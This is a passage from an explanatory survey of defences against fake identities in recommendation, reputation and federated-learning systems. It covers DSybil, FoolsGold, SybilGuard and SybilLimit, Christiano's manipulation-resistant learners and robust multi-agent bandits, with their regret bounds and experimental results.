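2. If the voters for some item have a combined trust of at least 1, DSybil recommends that item. If no item qualifies, it picks one at random.
3. If the user finds the item bad, everyone who voted for it loses half of their trust.
4. If the item is good and its voters' combined trust was below 1, DSybil shares ½ a unit among those who had none, then doubles the trust of all its voters.
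5. If the item is good and its voters' combined trust was already at least 1, no one's trust changes.

The last rule is the test for "enough help". Once trusted voters have identified a good item, further votes for it don't help the user, so DSybil does not reward them. Without this rule, a million fake identities could each reach a trust of 1 by voting for good items that were already popular. Each one's vote could then be enough to get a bad item recommended, for a total of about a million bad recommendations.

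The rule also lets fakes deny trust to honest voters by voting for good items until the combined trust reaches 1. But the user then gets a good recommendation, so the attacker can't hold the honest voters back without helping the user.

### How many bad recommendations DSybil can make

The guarantee depends on *guides*, honest voters who share the user's taste and so never vote for items the user would find bad. Let D be the smallest number of guides who together have voted for a fraction f of the good items, let p be the minimum share of items that are good, and let F be the largest number of fake votes on any one item. DSybil doesn't require any of these numbers, or the guides' identities, as input.

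When DSybil picks at random, the probability that it finds a good item that one of these D guides voted for is at least pf. The guide's trust then doubles. This can't happen often, because a guide's first share of trust is at least ½ divided by the number of voters, and no one's trust can exceed 2. If F is ten billion, each guide's trust can double at most 36 times, which limits the expected number of random picks.

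Fakes can also use earned trust to get bad items recommended, but each such item costs its voters at least ½ a unit. They can earn more only when a random pick turns out to be good, so the number of these bad items is limited too. Altogether, the expected number of bad recommendations is at most

((1 + 2p)/(pf)) × D × log₂(4(W + F))

where W is the largest number of honest votes on any item, and the logarithm is rounded up. With D = 5, f = 0.6, half of the items good and ten billion fake votes per item, this is 1,200 over the user's whole time on the service. Ten times as many fakes raise it to 1,300. Yu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the D log F growth by more than a constant factor. For D = 5, half of the items good and the same number of fakes, any algorithm can be made to give at least 82 bad recommendations.

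DSybil tolerates an unlimited number of fakes over time, but its guarantee requires a limit, F, on how many vote on each item. The guarantee is consistent with Resnick and Sami's impossibility result because its bound grows without limit as F does.

### Why a few heavy voters matter

The bound is useful only if D is small. Yu and colleagues argue that it usually is, because honest voting is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few people cast a very large share of the votes. They collected a year of Digg data, with about 500,000 users, 36,000 stories and 45 million votes. Fewer than five users were enough to cover 60 per cent of the stories, even when only one user in 100 counted as a guide. If everyone had voted equally often, it would have taken at least 240. The number needed stayed at around five after the researchers removed the 100 most active voters. This number rises quickly as f approaches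 1, so the guarantee doesn't require guides to cover every good story.

The number of items each honest person votes on therefore matters more than the number of honest people. If each honest voter voted on ten times as many items, D would fall by a factor of about ten, and so would the bound. Ten times as many honest voters with the same habits would only reduce each guide's possible doublings from 36 to about 33.

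To evaluate DSybil, Yu and colleagues imagined a user who reads 20 stories a day from 100 good and 100 bad ones. They calculated that at most about 12 per cent of the recommendations would be bad under the worst possible attack, with ten billion fake votes per story and an average of only 1,239 honest ones. This limit falls to 6 per cent if the user joins a day before the attack starts, and to 4 per cent if a month before. In simulations of particular attacks, DSybil did better than these limits.

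The Digg data contained no negative votes, so the researchers treated every real story as good, invented the bad ones and chose the guides at random. The results therefore show that a few active voters can cover most stories. They do not show how often real people with similar tastes agree about which stories are bad. DSybil can tolerate occasional disagreements, each of which adds a bounded amount to the loss. It does not suit services that need finer ratings, such as five-star reviews.

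### Looking for accounts that are too alike

The influence limiter and DSybil both need the user to say how a recommendation turned out. In federated learning, the server usually can't check a device's update this way because it doesn't see the training data. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) show that an attacker may then need only two fake devices. They trained a model to recognise handwritten digits using ten honest devices, each holding examples of a single digit. When they added two fakes that labelled images of 1 as 7, the model classified 96 per cent of 1s as 7s. Its accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2 to 88.8 per cent, so the attack would be easy to miss. The fakes succeeded because they outnumbered the one honest device that held 1s, and adding more honest devices without 1s would not have changed that.

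Their defence, FoolsGold, penalizes devices whose past updates are too alike. It compares the updates' directions because an attacker can easily change an update's size, but changing its direction makes the attack less effective. It also focuses on the parts of the model that most affect its output, so fakes can't disguise themselves with irrelevant differences. The designer doesn't need to estimate the number of attackers. However, each category must appear in at least one honest device's data. The server must also see every device's update separately, which rules out privacy techniques that reveal only the total.

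Attackers can respond by making their fakes look different from each other. Suppose an attacker wants to use two fakes to move the model in direction a. One can send a + v and the other a − v, where v is as long as a and at right angles to it. The two updates are then at right angles to each other and look unrelated, but v cancels out when the server adds them, leaving a push of 2a. If the server limits the length of updates, this disguise weakens the attack. When 100 fakes send equally long updates that are all at right angles to each other, their combined push is only ten times that of one fake.

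A single fake can evade FoolsGold without disguising its updates, because there are no other fakes for them to resemble. In Fung and colleagues' experiment without a defence, one fake caused the model to misclassify 36 per cent of 1s as 7s. An attacker who can see individual updates could also copy those of an honest device, as in Karimireddy and colleagues' attack. FoolsGold would then reduce the honest device's weight along with the copy's. Fung and colleagues exclude this attack by assuming that attackers see only the combined effect of everyone's updates.

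### Making identities expensive

Since all these defences weaken as the number of fakes grows, it helps if each one requires effort from the attacker. DSybil does this with computing puzzles. If an item receives more than, say, a billion votes, every identity has to solve a one-minute puzzle each week to keep voting. Yu and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need about a million hijacked computers to cast ten billion votes on one item. Douceur's objection that a powerful attacker can pass many such tests still applies, but it matters less when the harm grows only with the logarithm of the number of fakes.

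The bounds for Christiano's algorithm indicate how large his suggested entry fee might be. In the earlier example with 900 honest users, increasing the number of hostile identities from 100 to 8,100 adds 32 to each honest user's bound, ignoring constant factors. The total increase is 28,800, or 3.6 for each extra fake. If a terrible purchase costs a buyer 10 euros, a fee of about 36 euros would cover the extra loss. The next 81,000 fakes add only 0.22 each, so a fee of about 2 euros would cover those. But honest newcomers would also have to pay the fee, and most would not join a review site that charged 36 euros.

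Redistributing the money solves only part of this problem. If the system shared it equally among all identities, everyone would get back what they had paid, and fakes would cost nothing. The system could instead give each newcomer's fee to the identities that had already joined. An attacker who held a share β of those identities would recover that share of the fee for each new fake, and would also receive the same share of each honest newcomer's fee. A new fake would cost 90 per cent of the fee at β = 0.1, but only 10 per cent at β = 0.9. Even without an attacker, people who joined late would subsidise those who joined early.

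A *proof-of-personhood credential* limits the number of accounts without charging for them. An issuer checks that each applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, and a service then allows one account per credential. Ideally, the holder can use it without revealing who they are. In the earlier example of 80 honest people and one attacker with 20 accounts, the attacker would have only one account out of 81, so β would fall from 20 per cent to 1.2 per cent. The extra regret of √(kβ) over 1,000 decisions would fall from about 14 to 3.5.

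Yu and colleagues noted in 2009 that checking users' passports or credit cards raises privacy concerns, drives users away, and requires a central authority, which some networks don't have. Text-message checks fail if the attacker can get cheap phone accounts. Puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for computers don't work well either, because an attacker can repost them on another website for its visitors to solve. Yu and colleagues also thought that charging a fee could undermine what makes online recommendation services popular.

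A credential also shows only that a person obtained it, not who or what is using the account. Its holder could sell it, rent it out or let an AI system write the reports. The five-star reviewers whom sellers recruit on Facebook would pass any test of personhood, since they are real people with their own accounts. Even if a credential stops one of them from posting under twenty names, the one remaining review can still be dishonest. The influence limiter can restrict the harm from that review because a rater's influence depends only on whether their earlier ratings improved the predictions.

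## How much does it help to know which users are connected?

An attacker can open a thousand accounts in an afternoon, but it has to persuade honest people one at a time to link to those accounts as friends. If honest people are hard to fool, we can learn something from the pattern of links about who is honest that we can't learn from the reports.

Christiano's dissertation represents the links as a graph E, such as the friendships on a social network, in which every identity has d links. (This simplifies the formulas, but the algorithm doesn't require it.) Let β_E(H) be the fraction of honest users' links that lead outside H. If 100 of 1,000 accounts are hostile and accounts link to each other at random, β_E is 0.1, the same as β. If only one in 100 of the honest users' links leads to a hostile account, β_E is 0.01. An attacker who opens more accounts that link only to each other raises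 β but doesn't change β_E.

The earlier algorithm for experts can't use information about which users are connected, because it learns a separate filter for every identity. If an expert's advice suits one user, it probably suits that user's friends too, so the learner should move their filters together. To do that, it has to learn about the whole set H at once.

### Predicting labels without choosing a labelling

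In *online local learning*, each of N items has an unknown label. In each round, the learner sees two items, predicts their labels, and incurs a loss that depends on the prediction. The learner is compared with the best fixed labelling of all the items in hindsight. *Online Local Learning via Semidefinite Programming* (Christiano, 2014) gives examples such as predicting whether two documents belong to the same cluster, or which of two teams will win. In our setting, the items are identities, and the labels are "in H" and "not in H".

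There are far too many labellings to give each one its own weight, as with the specialists in the earlier section. Even when all the losses are known, finding the best labelling is NP-hard, so no known algorithm finds it quickly in every case.

The learner doesn't need a labelling, though. It only needs predictions about the one or two identities that are active, so it can store a table X of pairwise beliefs. Let X(u,v) be 1 if the learner is sure that u and v have the same label, −1 if it is sure that they have different labels, and 0 if it has no idea. (The full algorithm uses a larger table, with a row for each combination of identity and label, so that it can also read off the probability that u is in H.)

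If the table could contain any numbers, every pair would be a separate problem, and regret would be at least of order √(N²T). Christiano therefore requires the table to be a *positive semidefinite* matrix, meaning it could be the table of correlations of some set of random variables. Every real labelling meets this requirement, as does every mixture of labellings, but so do some other tables.

Suppose three users each appear to differ from the other two. With only two labels, at least one pair must match, so a mixture of labellings cannot give all three pairs more than a 2/3 chance of differing. A positive semidefinite table can give all three up to 3/4, and a table without that condition can give them up to 1. So the condition rules out most impossible beliefs, but not all. The learner may hold beliefs that fit no labelling, but this is harmless because its losses depend only on its predictions.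 Allowing these beliefs lets a computer search the tables in a reasonable time.

### A substitute for entropy

The learner picks the table that minimises past loss plus a *regularizer*, a function that favours undecided tables. Without the regularizer, its choice would change too easily. A good regularizer curves enough that one report can't move the table far, but its values must also span a narrow range. If that range has width R, regret is of order √(TR).

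Entropy is the natural choice for a probability distribution over labellings. It measures how undecided the distribution is, and its range is only N ln 2. But a table of pairwise beliefs may not correspond to any such distribution, and then this entropy is not defined for it.

The matrix X does always correspond to a set of normally distributed variables with those correlations. The normal distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution with given correlations, and that entropy is half the logarithm of the matrix's determinant, plus a constant. Christiano uses −log det(X + I) as the regularizer. Adding the identity matrix I keeps the logarithm finite. For two users, the determinant is 4 − X(u,v)², and its logarithm is 1.39 when the learner has no idea whether they match and 1.10 when it is certain either way.

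This regularizer has a range of order N, so regret is of order √(NT), which is the best possible for two labels, up to a constant. An earlier method by Hazan, Kale and Shalev-Shwartz used a different kind of entropy and had an extra factor of √(log N), or about 3.7 for a million users.

With L labels, the 2014 analysis gave a regret of order √(NL³T). Awasthi, Charikar and colleagues (2015), in *Label optimal regret bounds for online local learning*, reduced this to √(NLT) for the same algorithm. They also showed that a fast algorithm with lower regret would solve the *planted clique* problem, which is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph. Researchers widely believe this problem is hard. Without a limit on computing time, √(NT log L) is possible. The difference is small for two labels but would matter if the learner sorted users into many groups by taste.

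*Online linear optimization with the log-determinant regularizer* (2017) later applied the same regularizer to a wider family of matrix problems, including collaborative filtering, where the learner predicts which users will like which items.

### Adding the links

To use the graph, Christiano adds a term that rewards agreement between linked users:

R(X) = −log det(X + I) − (1/d) Σ X(u,v)

The sum counts every linked pair in both directions. If two users are linked only to each other, the added term changes the learner's starting value of X(u,v) from 0 to 1. The learner therefore treats them as having the same label until their reports provide evidence against this.

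Each expert reads its filter for the active user from its own table. When a report arrives, the expert adds its excess loss to that user's running total and recomputes the whole table. A single bad report therefore also lowers the expert's filters for the user's friends.

The cost of learning H is the gap between the regularizer's value for the true labelling and its lowest possible value. If few links cross the boundary of H, the true labelling earns almost the full reward for agreement, which is about N. The proof then has to show that no other table does much better. It works because a table can't be very undecided and also agree strongly along the links. The cost falls from order N to order

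N(β_E + (log d)/d)

For β_E = 0.01 and d = 100, (log d)/d is 0.046, so the total is 0.056N. This is 18 times smaller than N, which reduces regret by a factor of about 4. Most of the total, 0.046N, would remain even if no honest user had accepted a hostile user as a friend.

Part of that remainder is unavoidable. Suppose the graph consists of N/d separate clusters of d friends, and only one member of each cluster ever uses the system. Those users' friends provide no information, so the learner has N/d unrelated users to learn about. Christiano knows of no statistical reason for the extra factor of log d. Without it, the figure in the example would be 0.02N.

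These figures leave out constants that matter. The proved bound includes a factor of 16 on (log d)/d, so when each user has d = 100 links it is about 0.76N per label, compared with 0.69N without the graph. The proof shows no benefit from the graph until each user has somewhat more than 100 links. With 1,000 links each, the bound is about 0.13N, a fifth of the bound without the graph.

*A generalised log-determinant regularizer for online semi-definite programming and its applications* (Liu, Moridomi and colleagues, 2020) builds side information into the log-determinant differently, through a matrix that changes how the learner measures the size of its table. For the related problem of filling in a matrix from some of its entries, this removes a logarithmic factor from the bound on the number of mistakes, which makes the bound optimal.

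### Users who act only once

A graph lets the learner start from what it has learned about a user's friends. Without one, it can learn about a user only from that user's own reports, so the guarantee means little for someone who makes a single purchase.

The table shows the extra regret per honest user when everyone acts once. The worst possible loss is 1, so a figure of 1 or more means no protection. The figures are for β_E = 0.01 and leave out the regret from finding the best expert. For the two learners with filters, they also leave out constant factors.

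| Honest share of accounts | Pooling all reports | Separate filters | Graph, 100 links each | Graph, 1,000 links each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.2 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| 10% | 9 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

(The figure of 0.35 is slightly higher than the 0.32 in the earlier section because it divides the total among the honest users only.)

The graph helps most when about half of the accounts are hostile. In that case, pooling the reports or using separate filters guarantees nothing for a single purchase, but using the graph still rules out the worst outcomes. When 90 per cent of accounts are honest, pooling is at least as safe as using the graph.

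When only 10 per cent of users are honest, none of the methods guarantees anything for a single purchase. With 100 links per user, the graph version then does worse than separate filters, because its bound grows with the total number of rounds, including those that serve hostile accounts. An attacker can therefore weaken the bound by reporting more often. Each extra fake account also adds (log d)/d to the bound's term for learning H, even if no honest user links to it. Christiano leaves open whether a fast algorithm could use the graph and have a bound that depends only on the honest rounds.

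The graph bound is consistent with the earlier coin-toss argument, which showed that some extra regret per user is unavoidable, however many users there are. In that argument, users are assigned to H at random, so about half of their links lead outside H. This puts β_E near 0.5, where the graph bound is no better than the ordinary one.

### Using links to detect fake accounts

Computer scientists had already used the same premise to decide which accounts to let into a network. In *SybilGuard*, Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2006) call a link between an honest user and a fake account an *attack edge*. If an attacker has many fakes but few attack edges, cutting those edges would separate many accounts from everyone else. They argue that real social networks seldom have such bottlenecks. In a real network, the position of a random walk along the links soon stops depending on where the walk started,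 a property called *fast mixing*.

SybilGuard uses this without needing a map of the whole network:

1. Every user fixes a random rule that pairs each incoming link with an outgoing one. A route that arrives by a given link always leaves by the same link.
2. Each account follows a route of about 2,000 steps in a network of a million people, and registers its name with the users along the way.
3. An honest user accepts another account if their routes cross. Two honest routes of this length almost always do.
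4. A fake's route can reach the honest users only through an attack edge. All routes that pass through the same attack edge merge, and there is room for only one name at each step, so each attack edge admits at most about 2,000 fakes.

In a simulated network of a million people with 2,500 attack edges (links between honest and fake users), honest users running SybilGuard accepted each other 99.8 per cent of the time. But SybilGuard can admit 2,000 fakes per attack edge, so an attacker needs only about 500 attack edges for its fakes to outnumber the honest users. Above about 15,000 attack edges, SybilGuard no longer limits the number of fakes admitted.

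In *SybilLimit*, Yu, Gibbons and colleagues replace the long route with many short ones and compare only the last link of each. The chance that a route reaches a fake user is at most the number of attack edges times the number of steps, divided by the number of honest users. With 15,000 attack edges and a million honest users, that limit is 15 per cent for a ten-step route, but for a 2,000-step route it exceeds 100 per cent and so is no limit at all. SybilLimit accepts only about ten fakes per attack edge, so the attacker needs nearly 100,000 attack edges for accepted fakes to outnumber the honest users.

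No method that relies only on fast mixing can reduce this number to zero, because an attacker can attach a small cluster of fakes to each attack edge and the network will still mix as fast as an ordinary one of the same size.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether real networks mix fast, on data from two social networks, Friendster and LiveJournal, and from DBLP, a database of scientific papers in which they treated co-authors as friends. Routes of 10 steps were long enough for the social networks, and 15 for the co-authors, even though all three contain close-knit communities. However, the researchers first removed everyone with fewer than five links, so the tests don't show how well the method works for newcomers and people with few friends. The introduction to a later survey by Yu, in *Distributed Computing Column 43*, still called for a better understanding of the structure of social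 networks.

These systems accept or reject an account based on its position in the network, and they don't limit how much a fake account can lie once accepted. Christiano's learner uses links only as a starting assumption, which a user's own reports can overturn. An honest person with unusual friends may therefore get poor recommendations at first but isn't shut out.

### When the attacker can link to anyone

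In decentralised learning, devices train a model together without a central server, and each one averages its model with those of its neighbours. Werthenbach and Pouwelse designed a defence for this setting called SybilWall. They assume that the attacker can create any number of fake devices and connect them to any honest devices, so the defence doesn't rely on links between fake and honest devices being scarce.

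SybilWall extends FoolsGold and also relies on the fakes' models being alike. An attacker could defeat FoolsGold here by connecting only one fake to each honest device, so that no device saw two fakes to compare. SybilWall therefore has devices pass on signed records of their neighbours' models, so that each device can also compare its neighbours' models with those of more distant devices. It uses links to carry this evidence and doesn't treat a link itself as a sign of trust.

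The method assumes that each device can have only a limited number of neighbours, that at least one of them is honest, and that the attacker lacks the computing power to train a different model for every fake. A click farm with many real devices would break the last assumption.

In tests with 99 honest devices and four image datasets, SybilWall was the only method consistently among the best. It mostly stopped attacks that swapped two labels, but it only slowed *backdoor* attacks, whose success rate kept rising during training. These attacks teach the model to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a hidden pattern. Attackers did better with fewer fake accounts, so SybilWall removes the advantage of having many accounts but doesn't stop a single attacker. Combining it with a median made attacks less successful but also made the model less accurate.

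### How hard is it to befriend real people?

Christiano's graph bound, SybilGuard and SybilLimit all depend on how readily honest people link to fake accounts. None of the simulations measured this. Yu and colleagues set the number of attack edges themselves, then turned random members of the network into attackers until they reached that number.

Yu and colleagues intended a link to mean strong trust, as between coworkers or relatives, and warned that this differs from what "friend" means in an online chat room. People are less careful about links on large social networks. In 2011, Boshmaf and colleagues ran 102 automated accounts on Facebook for eight weeks. Strangers accepted 19 per cent of the first 5,053 friend requests. The accounts then sent 3,517 requests to friends of the people who had accepted, and 59 per cent of these succeeded. In the same year, Yang and colleagues found that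 fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network, blended in with ordinary users instead of forming tight clusters. Users and platforms may have become more careful since then.

The Facebook accounts gained about 30 friends each. At that rate, an attacker would need only 17 accounts to get the 500 links that overwhelm SybilGuard in a network of a million people, and about 3,300 to get the 100,000 that overwhelm SybilLimit. Christiano's bound is less sensitive to such links. If a million honest people have 100 friends each, raising β_E to 0.01 takes a million links, or about 33,000 accounts. Even then, the (log d)/d term would be larger than β_E because each person has so few friends. But β_E is an average over all honest users, and an attacker who befriends everyone in one small community can do much more harm there.

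Links offer little protection against reviewers recruited by sellers with free products, because these reviewers are real people whose friends are mostly honest. If a tenth of all users took such offers and were spread evenly through the network, β_E would be 0.1, the same as β. The cost of learning H with 100 links per user would then be about 0.15N, more than the 0.1N for separate filters that start open.

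### The computing cost

In every round, the learner has to solve a *semidefinite program* to find the best positive semidefinite table. Christiano notes that this takes more than quadratic time in the number of users. For a million users, even quadratic time would take 10¹² steps, or about 17 minutes at a billion steps per second. The experts algorithm also needs a separate table for each expert, whereas separate filters need only one small update per expert in each round.

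Most people have few friends compared with the size of the network, so nearly all possible links are absent. Christiano suggests that an algorithm might exploit this with random walks, as SybilGuard and SybilLimit do. He hopes for a running time nearly proportional to the number of users, and eventually for a version in which each user's device does a small share of the work. He leaves both problems open.

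## What if the learner sees only the result of the action it chose?

The filters in Christiano's experts algorithm use every expert's loss in every round, but a buyer normally reports only on the merchant the learner chose. With this *bandit* feedback, the learner has to estimate most of the losses it needs.

Like the single-learner algorithms described earlier, the algorithm scales up the results of merchants it rarely chooses. It divides the chosen merchant's reported loss by the probability of choosing that merchant, and records 0 for the others. This estimate is right on average but very noisy.

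Suppose the learner recommends merchant A with probability 0.25 and B with probability 0.75, and an honest user loses 0.40 with A and 0.50 with B. The expert "always A" then does better than the learner by 0.075 per round. The learner's estimate of the expert's loss minus its own is +1.2 when it chooses A and −0.5 when it chooses B, which averages to the correct −0.075. If a manipulator swaps the two losses, the estimates become +1.5 and −0.4, which average to +0.075. Over 20 purchases, chance typically moves either average by about 0.17, more than the gap of 0.15 between them. With full feedback, the learner would have seen the difference in a single report. It can't rely on remembering A's last loss, because losses may change from round to round.

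### Many rules, few actions

The noise depends on how many actions the learner chooses between, which can be few even when there are many experts. In the *contextual bandit* problem, each expert is a rule that recommends one of S actions based on the situation. If each of a million rules recommends one of the same two merchants, the learner can learn something about every rule from a report on either merchant.

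Christiano extends his experts algorithm to this problem. The main difficulty is that an expert's estimated losses vary most when it often recommends actions that the learner rarely takes, and the best expert may be one of these. Its filters then make more mistakes. To compensate, the algorithm gives every expert a discount on its loss, equal to the learning speed η times the square of its estimated difference from the learner (with very large estimates capped). The average discount is at most about ηS per round, so the cost of the noise is spread over all the experts. The regret on H is then of order

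ηST + (log M + R)/η

where R is the cost of learning H, which was 325 in the earlier example with 900 honest identities out of 1,000. With the best η, this is √(ST(log M + R)), or √S times the bound for full feedback.

Leaving out constant factors, with a million experts, 1,000 decisions per identity and two actions, the bound is about 29 per honest identity, compared with 166 for an identity that learns alone. With 1,000 actions, the bound rises to about 650, while the worst possible loss is 1,000.

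The learner loses two protections that it has with full feedback. The bound depends on the total number of rounds, so an attacker can weaken it by reporting more often. The learner also can't use information about who is friends with whom, because the filters based on friendships don't satisfy the stronger condition that the proof requires. Christiano leaves open whether such information can be used in this setting.

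### Why a long list of merchants defeats collaboration

If every merchant is a separate action, the bound guarantees nothing until each user has made about as many purchases as there are merchants. By then a user could have tried every merchant without help. Christiano proves that some limit of this kind is unavoidable.

In his proof, a coin toss decides whether the loss is 0 or 1 the first time a user buys from a merchant. Whenever the user returns to that merchant, the loss is 1. Every purchase therefore has an expected loss of at least 0.5, whatever the learner recommends. Suppose there are 1,000 users, 100 merchants and 50 purchases per user. No user can try more than half of the merchants, so there is at least one merchant that 500 or more users never try. For about 250 of those users, the coin toss would have given a loss of 0, and these users form H. That merchant offers them a loss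 of 0 in every round, but they lose about 25 each elsewhere. Adding more users doesn't reduce the loss per user.

The example is somewhat artificial, because the merchant would have turned bad if these users had gone back to it, so none of them could have achieved the benchmark. But it does show that the users who tried the merchant can't warn or encourage the others, because they can't tell from their own experience how the merchant would treat anyone else.

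Awerbuch and Kleinberg (2005), in *Competitive Collaborative Learning*, get a much stronger result by assuming that honest users form coalitions whose members can expect the same quality when they try the same product at the same time. Quality may change over time, and a constant fraction of all users are honest. The average regret per honest user then falls to any chosen small constant within a time that is polylogarithmic in the size of the problem, meaning that it grows like a power of the logarithm of that size. According to Awerbuch (2005), earlier methods needed time proportional to the size itself. For a problem of size one million, the square of the binary logarithm is about 400.

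The two results are compatible because the coin tosses violate Awerbuch and Kleinberg's assumption. The assumption is reasonable for films, which are the same for everybody. Christiano thinks it is likely to fail when some resources behave adversarially, for example when a merchant serves prolific reviewers well and everyone else badly.

### Accept or decline

A learner can also avoid the long list by making smaller decisions. In Christiano's *collaborative filtering* problem, a user comes across a merchant, and the learner decides only whether to go ahead with the purchase. Declining has a loss of 0. Accepting has a loss between −1 and 1, which the learner sees only if it accepts. A negative loss means the purchase was good. The benchmark for H is to choose the best fixed list of merchants in hindsight, accept every offer from merchants on it, and decline every other offer.

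There are only two actions, but 500 merchants can form 2⁵⁰⁰ lists. Online local learning, which stores a table of pairwise beliefs, can search these lists efficiently. But if the learner uses it directly to choose whom to trust, it guarantees a low total loss over all users, and manipulators can again use their own low losses to offset the honest users' high ones.

Christiano's solution is to learn *changes* to the current policy. Each labelling marks every user and every merchant as "in" or "out", and the marks tell the learner how to alter what it was going to do:

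- If the user and the merchant are both in, accept.
- If the user is in and the merchant is out, decline.
- If the user is out, change nothing.

(A third label does the same for the other party, for systems in which users deal with each other.)

When a user meets a merchant, the table gives a probability J that the change is "accept" and a probability C that it is "decline". If the learner was going to accept with probability q, the changed probability is J + (1 − J − C)q. The learner picks the value of q that the change leaves exactly where it was, which is

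q = J/(J + C)

With J = 0.3 and C = 0.1, for example, q is 0.75, and 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75 is 0.75 again.

This *fixed point* protects every group at once. The changes the learner considers have no effect on its policy, so they gain nothing. Online local learning guarantees that these changes do nearly as well as any fixed labelling, so no fixed labelling can gain much either. One such labelling marks the honest users and their best merchants as in, and everyone else as out. It would make honest users follow their best list and leave all other rounds unchanged, so its gain would be exactly the regret on H, which must therefore be small. False reports can't hide this regret, because the labelling changes nothing in the rounds that serve manipulators.

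### How much regret the filter allows

A learner that always declines a merchant never finds out whether the merchant has improved. Christiano's algorithm therefore accepts every offer with a probability of at least η. This adds up to ηT to the loss. It also keeps the estimates under control, since the learner never has to scale a loss up by more than 1/η, and the squares of the estimates average at most 1/η. Online local learning at a speed of η² then adds η² × T/η, which is another ηT, and N/η² for learning the labels. Altogether, the regret on H is of order

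ηT + N/η²

N is the total number of users and merchants. The two terms are equal when η = (N/T)^(1/3), which makes the regret of order N^(1/3)T^(2/3). For N = 1,000 and a million rounds, η is 0.1 and each term is 100,000.

Christiano's *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014) had already reached a bound of the same order with an algorithm that applies the changes gradually instead of solving for the fixed point.

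No algorithm can guarantee less than order √(NT), which is about 32,000 in the same example. To prove this, Christiano imagines a single user who meets 1,000 merchants in turn, 1,000 times each, with every loss decided by a coin toss between −1 and 1. The learner can expect a total of 0 whatever it does. But about half of the merchants will have been lucky, by an average of 25 each, and a list of just those merchants would have gained about 12,600. (The difference between 12,600 and 32,000 is the constant factor.)

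The gap between 100,000 and 32,000 seems to come from limited computing power. If the learner could treat each of the 2⁵⁰⁰ lists as an expert in the contextual bandit algorithm, its regret would be of order √(NT), because there are two actions and the logarithm of the number of lists is only about 347. Christiano knows of no statistical obstacle to a fast algorithm that does as well.

Friendship links help less here than they did with full feedback. In the earlier example with 1,000 links per user, the graph reduced the proved bound for learning H to about a fifth. The regret here depends on the cube root of that bound, so it falls only by a factor of about 1.7.

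The accept-or-decline model also leaves a lot of work to the user. The learner filters offers but doesn't look for the best one, so a loss of 0 has to mean "no better or worse than what I would otherwise do". Christiano points out that watching a good film should count as a loss if the user would otherwise have watched a great one. He considers the model unsuitable for someone choosing between hundreds of merchants who sell the same item.

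### Favours between strangers

The 2014 paper applies the same method to users who deal with each other. In each round, one user can give up 1 unit of value to do another a favour worth 1 + ε on average. Favours sometimes fail by chance, so when one is reported as failed, the community can't tell whether it was bad luck, the helper did nothing, or the recipient is denying a benefit. If a successful favour is worth ρ, then after k rounds per user the average honest user gains αεk, minus a term of order ρk^(2/3)/α, however many manipulators there are.

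How soon this becomes positive depends heavily on ε. Ignoring constants, if 90 per cent of users are honest and half of all favours succeed, it takes about 120 rounds per user when the recipient of a favour gains twice what the giver loses (ε = 1), but about 20,000 when the recipient gains only 10 per cent more than the giver loses (ε = 0.1).

A system of this kind also has to stop people from taking favours and never returning them. Christiano gives each user a balance, which rises when the user helps someone and falls when the user receives help. His first attempts changed balances by the value of the favour, but manipulators could hoard the currency and leave honest users unable to pay each other. The final version changes the logarithm of the balance instead. A user with a low balance then loses only a small amount for each favour, so the balance never reaches zero and honest users never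 have to refuse each other for lack of funds. For this to work without direct payments, any two honest users must expect to benefit equally from dealing with each other.

### Agents that swap recommendations

In all these systems, a central learner collects the reports and makes the decisions. *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2020) instead studies honest agents who each run their own bandit algorithm and occasionally ask other agents for advice. Some of the other agents are malicious and can recommend anything. There are M options. An option's average reward is the same for every honest agent, and the best option's average reward is higher than the others' by a gap of Δ.

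An agent that learns alone has regret of order M(log T)/Δ, where T is now the number of choices each agent makes. If everyone is honest, the agents can divide up the options, so that each one explores only its own permanent share plus two options recommended by others. At increasingly long intervals, each agent asks a random agent for its favourite option and replaces the worse of its two recommended options with the answer. The best option eventually reaches everyone, and regret falls by a factor of about N.

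One liar is enough to cancel this benefit, even if it recommends options at random. Each honest agent eventually has to try every bad option often enough to reject it, as if it were learning alone.

Vial and colleagues therefore let agents block each other. Each interval between requests is a phase. If a recommended option isn't the one an agent uses most in the following phase, the agent blocks the recommender until the phase whose number is the square of the current one. An agent blocked in phase 10 stays blocked until phase 100, and if it then gives bad advice again, until phase 10,000. In their experiments, a million rounds span only 1,000 phases, so the second block would outlast the run. Early blocks have to be short because honest agents also give bad advice before they have enough data, and blocking them for long would stop the best option from spreading.

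With blocking, regret is of order

(βN + M/(αN)) × (log T)/Δ

or the regret of learning alone, if that is lower. *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs* (2022) explains the formula as a bandit problem with fewer options, namely the agent's own share and a few bad recommendations from each liar. The table shows how many options an honest agent effectively has to explore when there are 100 options and 25 honest agents.

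| Malicious agents | Learning alone | Sharing without blocking | Sharing with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 5 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 14 |
| 96 or more | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With the theorem's constants, the figure for ten malicious agents is about 41 instead of 14. The theorem also adds a term that doesn't grow with T but exceeds 10²⁰ for the settings in the experiments, so it guarantees nothing over any realistic period. The evidence for shorter periods comes from simulations. With 25 honest agents, 10 malicious ones and 100 options, blocking cut regret to less than half that of the unprotected algorithm. Regret was closer to that of agents who knew from the start which agents were malicious than to that of agents who never communicated. This held even when the malicious agents could see everyone's data and always recommended to each honest agent the bad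 option it had tried least.

Honest agents can tolerate a malicious majority if there are enough options. With 10,000 options, 10 honest agents and 1,000 malicious ones, an honest agent effectively explores about 2,000 options. As in Christiano's experts algorithm, a malicious majority is tolerable because each honest agent tests the advice for itself. But here the extra exploration grows in direct proportion to the number of malicious agents, which makes fake identities a serious threat. Vial and colleagues suspect that this growth is unavoidable, since a malicious agent can behave honestly until late in the process.

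### Sharing results instead of recommendations

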